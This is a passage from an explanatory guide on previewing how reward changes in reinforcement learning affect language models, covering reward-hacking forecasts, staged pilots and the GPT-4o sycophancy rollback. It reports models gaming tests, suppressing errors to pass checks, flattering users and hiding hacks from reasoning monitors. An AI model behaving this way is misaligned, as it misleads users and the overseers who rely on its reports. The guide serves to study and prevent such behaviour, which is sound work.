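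2. It looks up the reward for each response, subtracts the average for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. GRPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, does the same.
3. It uses these relative rewards to update the probabilities for all 992 problems, including those that did not come up.

The update works on log odds. For hacking on a given problem,

log(hacking / other) now = log(hacking / other) at the start + Δ

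and correct answers have a Δ of their own. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, hacks in 1% and does something else in 79%. If training raises Δ to 1 for correct answers and 4 for hacking, the shares become 29%, 29% and 42%.

Each Δ starts at zero and changes at every step t according to

g(t) = a(t) · Δ(t) + b(t)

m(t+1) = c · m(t) + (1 − c) · g(t)

Δ(t+1) = Δ(t) + ρ(t) · m(t+1)

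The coefficient a strengthens or weakens the change that has already happened, and b adds a new change. Both depend on the labels and relative rewards from step 2. The second line smooths the signal over several steps. c controls the amount of smoothing, and ρ follows the learning rate.

To calculate a and b, SimHack learns how strongly reinforcing a behaviour on one problem affects behaviour on every other problem. Its forecast can therefore include a rewarded hack on one problem making hacking more likely on others. The preview made by reweighting a log leaves out this effect.

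Deng and colleagues fitted the SimHack simulator to ten training runs of Qwen3-0.6B, all with the same recipe. They chose the simulator's settings to make the observed mix of labels at each step as probable as possible, then froze them. They tested the simulator on eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter version that they had not used for fitting. These recipes varied the learning rate, the number of responses per problem and the order of the problems. They simulated each recipe 100 times and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe.

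The simulated median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. Predicting the onset in five of the real runs from the other five gave an error of 23.5%. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets across recipes was 0.85 for SimHack and 0.67 for the five real runs. A simulator can predict onset better than real runs can because onset varies a lot by chance, and five runs give only a rough estimate of the median.

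These averages include one recipe with a low learning rate on which both methods had no error, probably because hacking never took over before the runs ended. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting unusually early onsets (the 20th percentile), which matter most to a cautious team.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model took about 49. The simulator takes less compute than one real run per recipe once a team compares three recipes, not counting the roughly one million responses needed for the starting probabilities.

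Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that did best in simulation and tested them in real runs. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the model solved slightly more problems before hacking took over. The comparison included no hand-made orders that the simulator had rejected, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the simulator and how much from the designs. Across all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives.

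### Why the initial hacking rate is not enough

Deng and colleagues found that a lower count of hacks in the log doesn't reliably mean a later onset, so a team can't use the count in place of the simulator. A model that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach the onset than one that rarely hacked. The same starting model also reached it at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate.

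Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) seems to contradict this. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. Each row of the table is a separate run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
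| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Here the initial rate predicts the order perfectly, but these runs used the same model, prompt and training settings, and only the word changed. In another set of runs, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" every time and changed how the model earned points for the visible task, a short text that had to meet several requirements. The word took over after 38 steps when the model earned points only for meeting every requirement, which it almost never managed, and after 77 steps when it earned points for the average across seven requirements, on which it could steadily improve.

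According to Prime Intellect, the two sources of reward compete. When the model can't improve on the visible task, or already does it perfectly, the hidden reward accounts for most of the difference in reward between responses, so training reinforces the word. A rule against the hack can backfire. Banning the letter "v" rules out "silver", but it also made the visible task harder, and the word came to dominate responses sooner. A team that adds a strict rubric criterion to block a known exploit could have the same problem.

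### Could a simulator forecast a new reward?

None of the SimHack experiments changed the reward function. Deng and colleagues tested a second loophole, in which the model can hard-code the answers to visible examples, but they refitted the simulator for it and kept the same reward formula. In Lucas's terms, the fitted values held when the recipe and model size changed, but nobody has shown that they hold when the reward changes. Prime Intellect's results give reason to doubt that they would, since changing the reward for the legitimate task doubled the time a hack took to spread.

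A team could enter new rewards for SimHack's three labels, but a new reward function usually changes more than those three values. A rubric with an extra criterion would give different scores to responses that SimHack puts in the same category. SimHack also learns separate values for each problem, so it has none for new prompts. And because it depends on a detector for a known loophole, it would count an unanticipated exploit as "other", although the team may most need to know about such exploits.

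To stay as close as possible to the tested use, a team could train a small model on the new reward several times, label its responses and fit a simulator to those runs. The team could then use the simulator to forecast a larger model's training under various recipes, for the exploits the small model had found. Most of the information about the new reward would then come from the small runs.

### Short runs

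The most direct preview is to start training on the new reward and stop early. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how well the start of a run predicts the rest, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of training, mostly on mathematics. They found that the pass rate R on problems held back from training follows an S-shaped curve:

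R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. M is the computation at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Under this formula, the ranking of two recipes can easily reverse as compute grows. Suppose both start at a pass rate of 0.20 with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.50 and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 0.60 but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 hours, the faster recipe leads 0.35 to 0.30. After 30,000 hours, it trails 0.49 to 0.56. Khatri and colleagues found real recipes whose rankings reversed this way and recommend comparing the fitted curves instead of the latest scores.

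The forecasts were accurate for stable recipes. In one run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate at 100,000. But the fits were more reliable when they excluded about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and the largest runs were only two or three times as long as the portion used for fitting. A forecast that needs a third to half of the run can help a team decide whether to continue it, but comes too late to help them decide whether to start.

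The curve also forecasts the reward, which in mathematics is close to true value. With a rubric or a reward model, reward and true value can diverge, and an S-shaped curve can't forecast a decline because it never turns down. When Mahmoud and colleagues ran medical training with a weak grader, the HealthBench score began to fall only after step 200, so a 200-step preview would have looked like a success.

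Some flaws take a longer preview run to detect than others. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, performance on coding tasks collapsed soon after the model learned to game the tests. With sycophancy, reward and true performance rose together for a long time before they diverged. A short run would probably have caught the coding exploit but missed the sycophancy.

### Small models

Training a small model past the point where true value might fall takes relatively little compute, and several results suggest that its behaviour can predict that of larger models. Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. With a weak grader, Mahmoud and colleagues also measured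 much the same exploitation at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Forecasts of task performance have also held up at larger scales. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a formula to runs of 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, then used it to choose how to divide the training data for a 14-billion-parameter model trained with at least four times as much computation. The chosen division beat the alternatives by 4.0 to 8.4 percentage points.

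But rankings can change with the training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tested whether training datasets rank in the same order on small language models as on large ones. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates but above 0.92 at much smaller ones. The runs used ordinary language-model training, without a reward. In a reward trial, a lower learning rate would also slow adaptation, so a team using this method would need more steps to see the same exploit.

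Some effects don't carry over to larger models. Prime Intellect tested whether extra prompt instructions changed how quickly "silver" took over. In the 1-billion-parameter model, telling the model it could optimise for any scoring pattern sped up the hack from 64 steps to 51. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the hack took over after 66 steps without that instruction, but had not taken over after 100 steps with it. A small model may also be unable to carry out an exploit that a more capable one would find.

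The forecast also depends on the model family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models learned to hack coding problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models generalized hacking to new problems much faster. A team planning to train a GPT-OSS model could therefore get false reassurance from a preliminary trial with Qwen.

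A team also can't save money by comparing candidate starting models before any reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models that were fine-tuned in various ways and then given identical reinforcement learning. For one 1.7-billion-parameter model, the fine-tuning method that scored best before reinforcement learning scored worst after it.

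Trial runs also vary by chance, and in the SimHack experiments even five full-size runs gave only a rough estimate of when hacking began. If hacking starts at step 150 in a small run with one reward and at step 180 in a small run with another, the difference could easily be due to chance. A team with enough compute for ten small runs may learn more by testing two rewards five times each than by testing ten rewards once each.

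## Piloting a change to a reward model or rubric

In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It had done well in almost every check before release.

For major updates to GPT-4o, OpenAI often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

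Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that the thumbs signal was too easy to over-optimise, and that OpenAI had added complexity to its training faster than it had extended its evaluations. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. With thumbs clicks, the same person always does both.

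### What each check missed

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Someone who wants encouragement to make a bad decision isn't malicious, so these tests were unlikely to expose the problem.

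In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs clicks, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used ChatGPT. The users seemed to like the model, and probably did, but thumbs clicks were now part of the reward, so the test partly measured what training had just optimised. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

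Only the expert testers noticed anything. Some said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI decided to rely on the favourable numbers despite these doubts.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

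OpenAI then announced that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but a different flaw could still get through. The goblin metaphors, for example, spread through later models before anyone thought to count them.

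### A pilot in six stages

A staged pilot starts with the checks that take the least time and compute, then lets agents adapt more at each stage. This way, reviewers catch the flaws they can find in an afternoon before anyone starts a training run.

| Stage | Question answered | Adaptation allowed | Likely blind spot | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score the log | Does the new rubric score old responses sensibly? | None | Behaviour missing from the log | Graders disagree about a criterion, or poor answers score highest |
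| Compare paired responses | Do experts agree with the new rubric where it differs from the old one? | Selection among the old model's responses | Responses that the old model almost never writes | Experts reject many of the new rubric's top choices |
| Search for exploits | Can a useless answer earn a high score? | Deliberate search by another model | How likely training is to find each flaw | A useless answer scores as well as a good one |
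| Short training trial | What does training on the new rubric make more common? | The early part of a run, usually in a small model | Exploits that develop slowly or need a more capable model | Quality falls below that of a model trained on the old rubric |
| Full training | Does quality keep rising with the reward? | The model's full response | Users' reactions | Reward rises while quality falls at two checks in a row |
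| Release to a few users | How do people respond at first? | The first days or weeks of human adaptation | Slow changes in habits, and rare harms | Users do worse than a comparison group, or testers report a serious problem |

The team with the health assistant can take its warning-sign criterion through these stages. (All of the team's results here are invented.) It re-scores last month's responses, mainly to test the grader. Xiaomi similarly tested rubrics for office tasks by running the same grader repeatedly and comparing several graders, because disagreement suggests that a criterion is ambiguous. Graders can also agree and be wrong, so Xiaomi collected attempts from models of different abilities and had a review agent look for criteria that rejected valid work or accepted incomplete work. In the health team's log, two graders disagree about whether "get help if you're worried" names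 a warning sign, so the team rewrites the criterion to require a specific symptom.

Next, reviewers compare two responses to the same prompt without seeing the scores. The most informative pairs are the ones the two rubrics rank differently. In the feverish-child table, the new rubric gives different scores to the two responses in about a quarter of random pairs, all of which tie under the old rubric. A reviewer would agree with the new rubric on 94% of these pairs, because page-long lists are rare in random pairs. Reviewers should therefore also see the new rubric's best-of-16 choices, about 15% of which are page-long lists.

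Reviewers can also edit a response. They add four irrelevant warning signs to a good answer that has two relevant ones. The score rises by a point, but the answer gets worse. In the log, answers that named warning signs also tended to be more careful in general. Here only the warning signs have changed, so the test isolates their effect.

The team revises the rubric so that warning signs earn points only if they are relevant and the answer opens with the right next step. Xiaomi used a stricter version of this idea for some coding tasks, multiplying the test result (zero or one) by scores for the quality of the solution and of the work behind it, so a failed solution earned nothing. In the health example, the page-long list falls from six points to three, while the best answers keep their five. By reweighting the log, the team now forecasts an average true value of 9.4 with β = 1 and almost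 10 with β = 0.25. The forecast covers only the four kinds of response in the table, so the team still needs to look for others.

The team uses a second model to search for answers that earn full marks but would not help a parent. The search shows that opening with "Call an ambulance" earns full marks for almost any symptom. The team adds a requirement that the urgency fit the symptoms, then repeats the search.

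For the trial, the team trains one copy of a small model on the revised rubric and another on the old rubric, for the same number of steps. The old-rubric copy is a control that lets the team separate the effect of the new criterion from the effect of more training. Experts rate the revised-rubric copy higher on urgent questions, but it also lists warning signs in 40% of its answers to harmless questions, such as how to stop hiccups, compared with 5% for the control. The team adds harmless questions to the training prompts and deducts points for needless warnings. The deduction changes the reward, so the team re-scores the log and repeats the exploit search before another trial.

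Xiaomi piloted a grader that compares successful solutions to the same coding task before relying on it. It trained the smaller of its two models on coding alone, with and without the grader, using a batch size of 128 instead of the 1,568 in its main runs. Without the grader, responses quickly grew longer and more of them hit the length limit, which made it hard to keep improving the pass rate. With the grader, the pass rate was still improving at step 52.

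A trial can also help explain why a behaviour spreads. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the health team knew which pressure had produced the needless warnings, it could remove the cause instead of adding a deduction for them.

The team then runs full training, with regular checks by experts and saved checkpoints so that it can return to an earlier model if quality falls. In the last stage, the team releases the new model to a small share of users, while a comparison group keeps the old one. This stage is poor at finding rare harms. If the new model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000, the pilot needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance that this happens at least once, and someone still has to notice it.

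### Changes that look harmless alone

The GPT-4o update shows why a team should test its changes together as well as singly. Suppose a model can answer candidly or with flattery, and the main reward favours the candid answer by two points. One proposed change adds a thumbs signal that favours flattery by 1.5 points. Another halves the weight of the main reward. The starting model flatters in 20% of responses, and β is 0.25. The formula for the ideal policy gives these rates (the numbers are again invented):

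| Changes made | Candid answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 points | 0.008% |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.5 points | 3.3% |
| Main reward halved only | 1 point | 0.5% |
| Both | −0.5 points | 65% |

Neither change alone produces much flattery, so a team that tested them separately might approve both. But the thumbs signal multiplies the odds of flattery by about 400, halving the main reward multiplies them by about 55, and the two changes together multiply them by about 22,000. A team should therefore compare the odds of a bad behaviour before and after each change, even if the behaviour stays rare. This requires large samples or prompts designed to invite flattery, because ordinary testing can't distinguish rates of 0.008% and 0.5%.

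Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. Five changes have 32 combinations, including making none of them. A team can learn much of what it needs from 12 training runs: one with no changes, one with each change alone, one with all five, and five that each leave out one change. If the full combination leads to bad behavior, the last five runs show which changes that behavior depends on.

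Each of these runs should also be repeated with different seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, such as the order of the prompts. Evaluating more answers from the same run reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the chance differences between runs. Suppose those differences have a standard deviation of two percentage points, and reviewers pass about half of the answers. With one run per rubric and 5,000 answers from each run, the difference in pass rate between two rubrics has a standard error of 3.0 points. With five runs per rubric and 1,000 answers from each run, the standard error is 1.6 points for the same amount of reviewing.

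Small evaluations can be even more misleading. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recalls a comparison whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error of one score is about 8 points with 36 samples and 2 points with 500.

### Measures kept out of the reward

A team needs at least one held-out measure, an estimate of quality that does not influence the reward. In one of Verma's runs, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

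The measure should also have different flaws from the reward, so a second grader with the same rubric is not enough. For the health assistant, the team could ask doctors for an overall rating without showing them the rubric, and run separate tests for sycophancy and needless alarm.

In Xiaomi's trial, separate audits assessed the code from a maintainer's point of view, alongside the pass rates. They found that models trained without the comparing grader increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation and changed settings just for the evaluation. These behaviors made the code more likely to pass the tests, so the pass rate could not have exposed them.

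Xiaomi also held back some of its harnesses, the software through which a model uses tools and edits files, training on four simple ones and testing on three others. The average pass rate on those three rose from about 50% to 66%, closing some of the gap with the pass rate on the training harnesses. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of the training harnesses, though both groups used the same benchmark.

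A measure can lose its value if the team uses it too often to make choices, even if it never enters the reward. Suppose 20 rubrics are equally good, and the held-out measure has a standard error of two points. The highest-scoring rubric will, on average, beat the mean of the 20 by 3.7 points through luck alone. The team should therefore reserve one set of prompts for the final decision.

The same care applies to the signs a team uses to detect cheating. Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% rarer, but the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

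Measures of user behaviour have the same weakness. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. One participant gave the example of a team that finds, in past experiments, that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days. If the team then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, 7-day engagement will rise, but it may no longer predict 60-day engagement in the same way.

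### Records that allow re-scoring

Storing the score for each part of a rubric makes the next reward change easier to test. Suppose an answer earned one point for tone, two for the next step and two for warning signs. A team that stored those scores can quickly calculate the answer's total with half the weight on warning signs, without grading it again. It can't do this if it stored only the total of five points.

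The full text matters too, since a future criterion may concern something that no current criterion measures. For every response, the team should save:

- the prompt, the response and the probability that the model gave it;
- the grader's verdict on each criterion, with its explanation if it writes one;
- the versions of the model, rubric, grader and grader's instructions;
- the training settings, including β, the seed and the training step.

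Recording version numbers helps prevent the team from mistaking a change in the grader for a change in the answers. If the grader's supplier updates it in June, scores from May and July may differ even for identical answers. The team can check for this by re-scoring a fixed sample of old responses with the new grader.

Old records also contain behaviour that training has since removed. Dangerous dosage advice, for example, stops appearing in new logs once a penalty for it works, so the team needs the older responses to test what the penalty does.

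Text costs much less to store than to generate. Each step of Xiaomi's main training runs processed roughly 3 billion tokens, which is 12 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. Privacy is a harder problem than storage when the prompts come from real users, since the team may have to delete or anonymise them. The team can keep a smaller permanent set of prompts written by staff or by people who have agreed to long-term storage.

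### Stopping rules

OpenAI had to weigh its testers' doubts against good results when the model was ready to launch. Lambert observes that researchers and engineers tend to trust measurements over gut feelings. A team can reduce the pressure to discount such doubts by deciding in advance what would make it stop the pilot.

The health team might stop training if the marks doctors give the model fall significantly below the control's at two checks in a row. Requiring two checks prevents many false alarms. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%, but the chance of two in a row is only about 2%. Checks on the same run aren't fully independent, so the 2% figure is too low, but the rule still helps. The team shouldn't wait for a second check after a dangerous failure, such as the model telling a parent to ignore signs of meningitis.

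Qualitative evidence also needs a rule. The team could agree not to release a model that two of its five testers independently object to until someone has found out what they noticed. Testers might have identified GPT-4o's sycophancy if they had spent a few more hours talking to it to find out what felt wrong. This rule lets testers' doubts delay a release without letting one person's taste decide every launch.

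A stopping rule should also specify who can overrule it and require that person to give a written reason. Otherwise the team may quietly change the threshold when a promising model misses it.

### Users who adapt slowly

A short release can measure people's first reactions, but their habits may take months to change. In Google's search advertising, for example, showing more ads can raise revenue immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ones gradually stop paying attention to ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls this ads blindness.

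An ordinary A/B test mixes the effect of the changed page on clicks with the effect of changes in the users themselves. The second effect is usually much smaller, so a seasonal change in the first can hide it. Hohnhold et al. found it basically impossible to remove these seasonal changes with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment's design instead.

One group of users saw the old advertising system for several months while another saw the new one. Both groups then got the same system in a post-period, so any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned earlier. The drawback was that the team got no result until the end of the study.

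The team added a second experiment to follow the change as it happened. Every day it randomly chose some users of the old system, gave them the new one for that day only, and compared their clicks with those of people who had been using the new system all along. Both groups saw the same system that day, so the difference again came from habit. In ten studies of this kind, people's willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially.

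Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people became less likely to click on ads after seeing poor ones and more likely after seeing good ones. The relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to drove this change. Google eventually cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half, which benefited both users and the business.

Warnings from a health assistant could have the same problem. Suppose the new rubric at first makes 4 percentage points more users act on an urgent warning. As people get used to seeing warnings in many answers, they pay less attention, which eventually costs 6 points. If half of that loss develops in the first month and it follows an exponential curve, the net effect is

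| Time since release | Net change in users who act on an urgent warning |
|---|---|
| First day | +3.9 points |
| Two weeks | +2.3 points |
| One month | +1.0 points |
| Three months | −1.3 points |
| Eventually | −2.0 points |

A two-week pilot would find a clear benefit but miss the harm, which begins only after about seven weeks. Adding more users would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't improve the forecast. Google's design could detect the loss of attention earlier. Each day, the team would switch some users from the old model to the new one and compare their responses to the same kind of warning with those of long-term users of the new model. If the assistant remembers past conversations, this comparison is less reliable because the model's stored information about the two groups also differs.

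Reversals like this seem to be uncommon. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that short and long experiments usually show effects in the same direction. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But the workshop participants named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. When Facebook removed several quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users, including one against clickbait, the group was more active after a month and less active after two years. YouTube found the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

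A reward change for an assistant is usually a change to content quality, so the exceptions may be a better guide than the average. Flattery in particular resembles clickbait because people may enjoy each instance and still come to trust the source less. The evidence comes from feeds, search and streaming, and Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots.

The users in a small pilot may also be unrepresentative. A short test is most likely to include the most active users, and people who volunteer for an early version may be more interested in the technology than most. Someone who asks a health question twice a year is unlikely to appear in a two-week release, but may have the most to lose from a bad answer.

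Releasing the change while keeping a small random group on the old reward for several months is more practical than waiting two years to release a model. Few teams can wait that long, and by then they would have replaced the model several times. Later updates should reach both groups where possible, because otherwise the comparison will measure the combined effect of the reward change and those updates.

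### What a pilot costs and what a team can undo

A pilot takes money and delays improvements, so its value depends on what it might prevent. Ignoring false alarms, it is worth running if

cost of the pilot < p · q · L

where p is the chance that the change is harmful, q is the chance that the pilot would reveal the harm in time, and L is the loss if it doesn't. Suppose a training trial costs $50,000, one change in ten is harmful and the trial catches half of the harmful ones. It is worth running if L is more than $1 million. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. If a harmful change would waste the whole run, the trial would pay for itself with the larger model even before counting any harm to users. With the smaller model, it would fall just short.

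L is smaller when a change is easy to reverse. Before release, a team can discard a bad model and lose only the work and computation that went into it. After release, it can limit the damage if it has kept the old model ready to run and has practised switching back. OpenAI could change the system prompt in one night and restore the old version in about a day.

But restoring the model doesn't undo what people did on its advice. According to OpenAI, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. If all of them had used the sycophantic version and it had led one in 100,000 into a seriously harmful decision, that would be 5,000 people. Releasing it to 1% of users would have reduced the number to 50, but might also have delayed discovery of the problem, because fewer people would have complained.

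Habits can also outlast a reversal. Google's post-period worked because people kept behaving differently after their pages returned to normal. Users who learned to skim past health warnings may keep doing so under the old rubric. The effect can also persist if responses from the withdrawn model enter later training sets, so the team should label and exclude them.

These drawbacks suggest different pilots for different changes. A reworded formatting criterion may need only the first three stages and a quick way to revert, provided the KL penalty is strong enough to prevent sudden shifts in behaviour. A new signal based on users' approval should go through the whole sequence, with a group left on the old reward, since both the model and its users will adapt to it. Where a large change can be split, smaller steps usually reduce the backtest's error, and they make it easier to tell which step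 caused a problem. The team should still compare the current model with the one from before the first step, because losses too small to notice at each step can add up.
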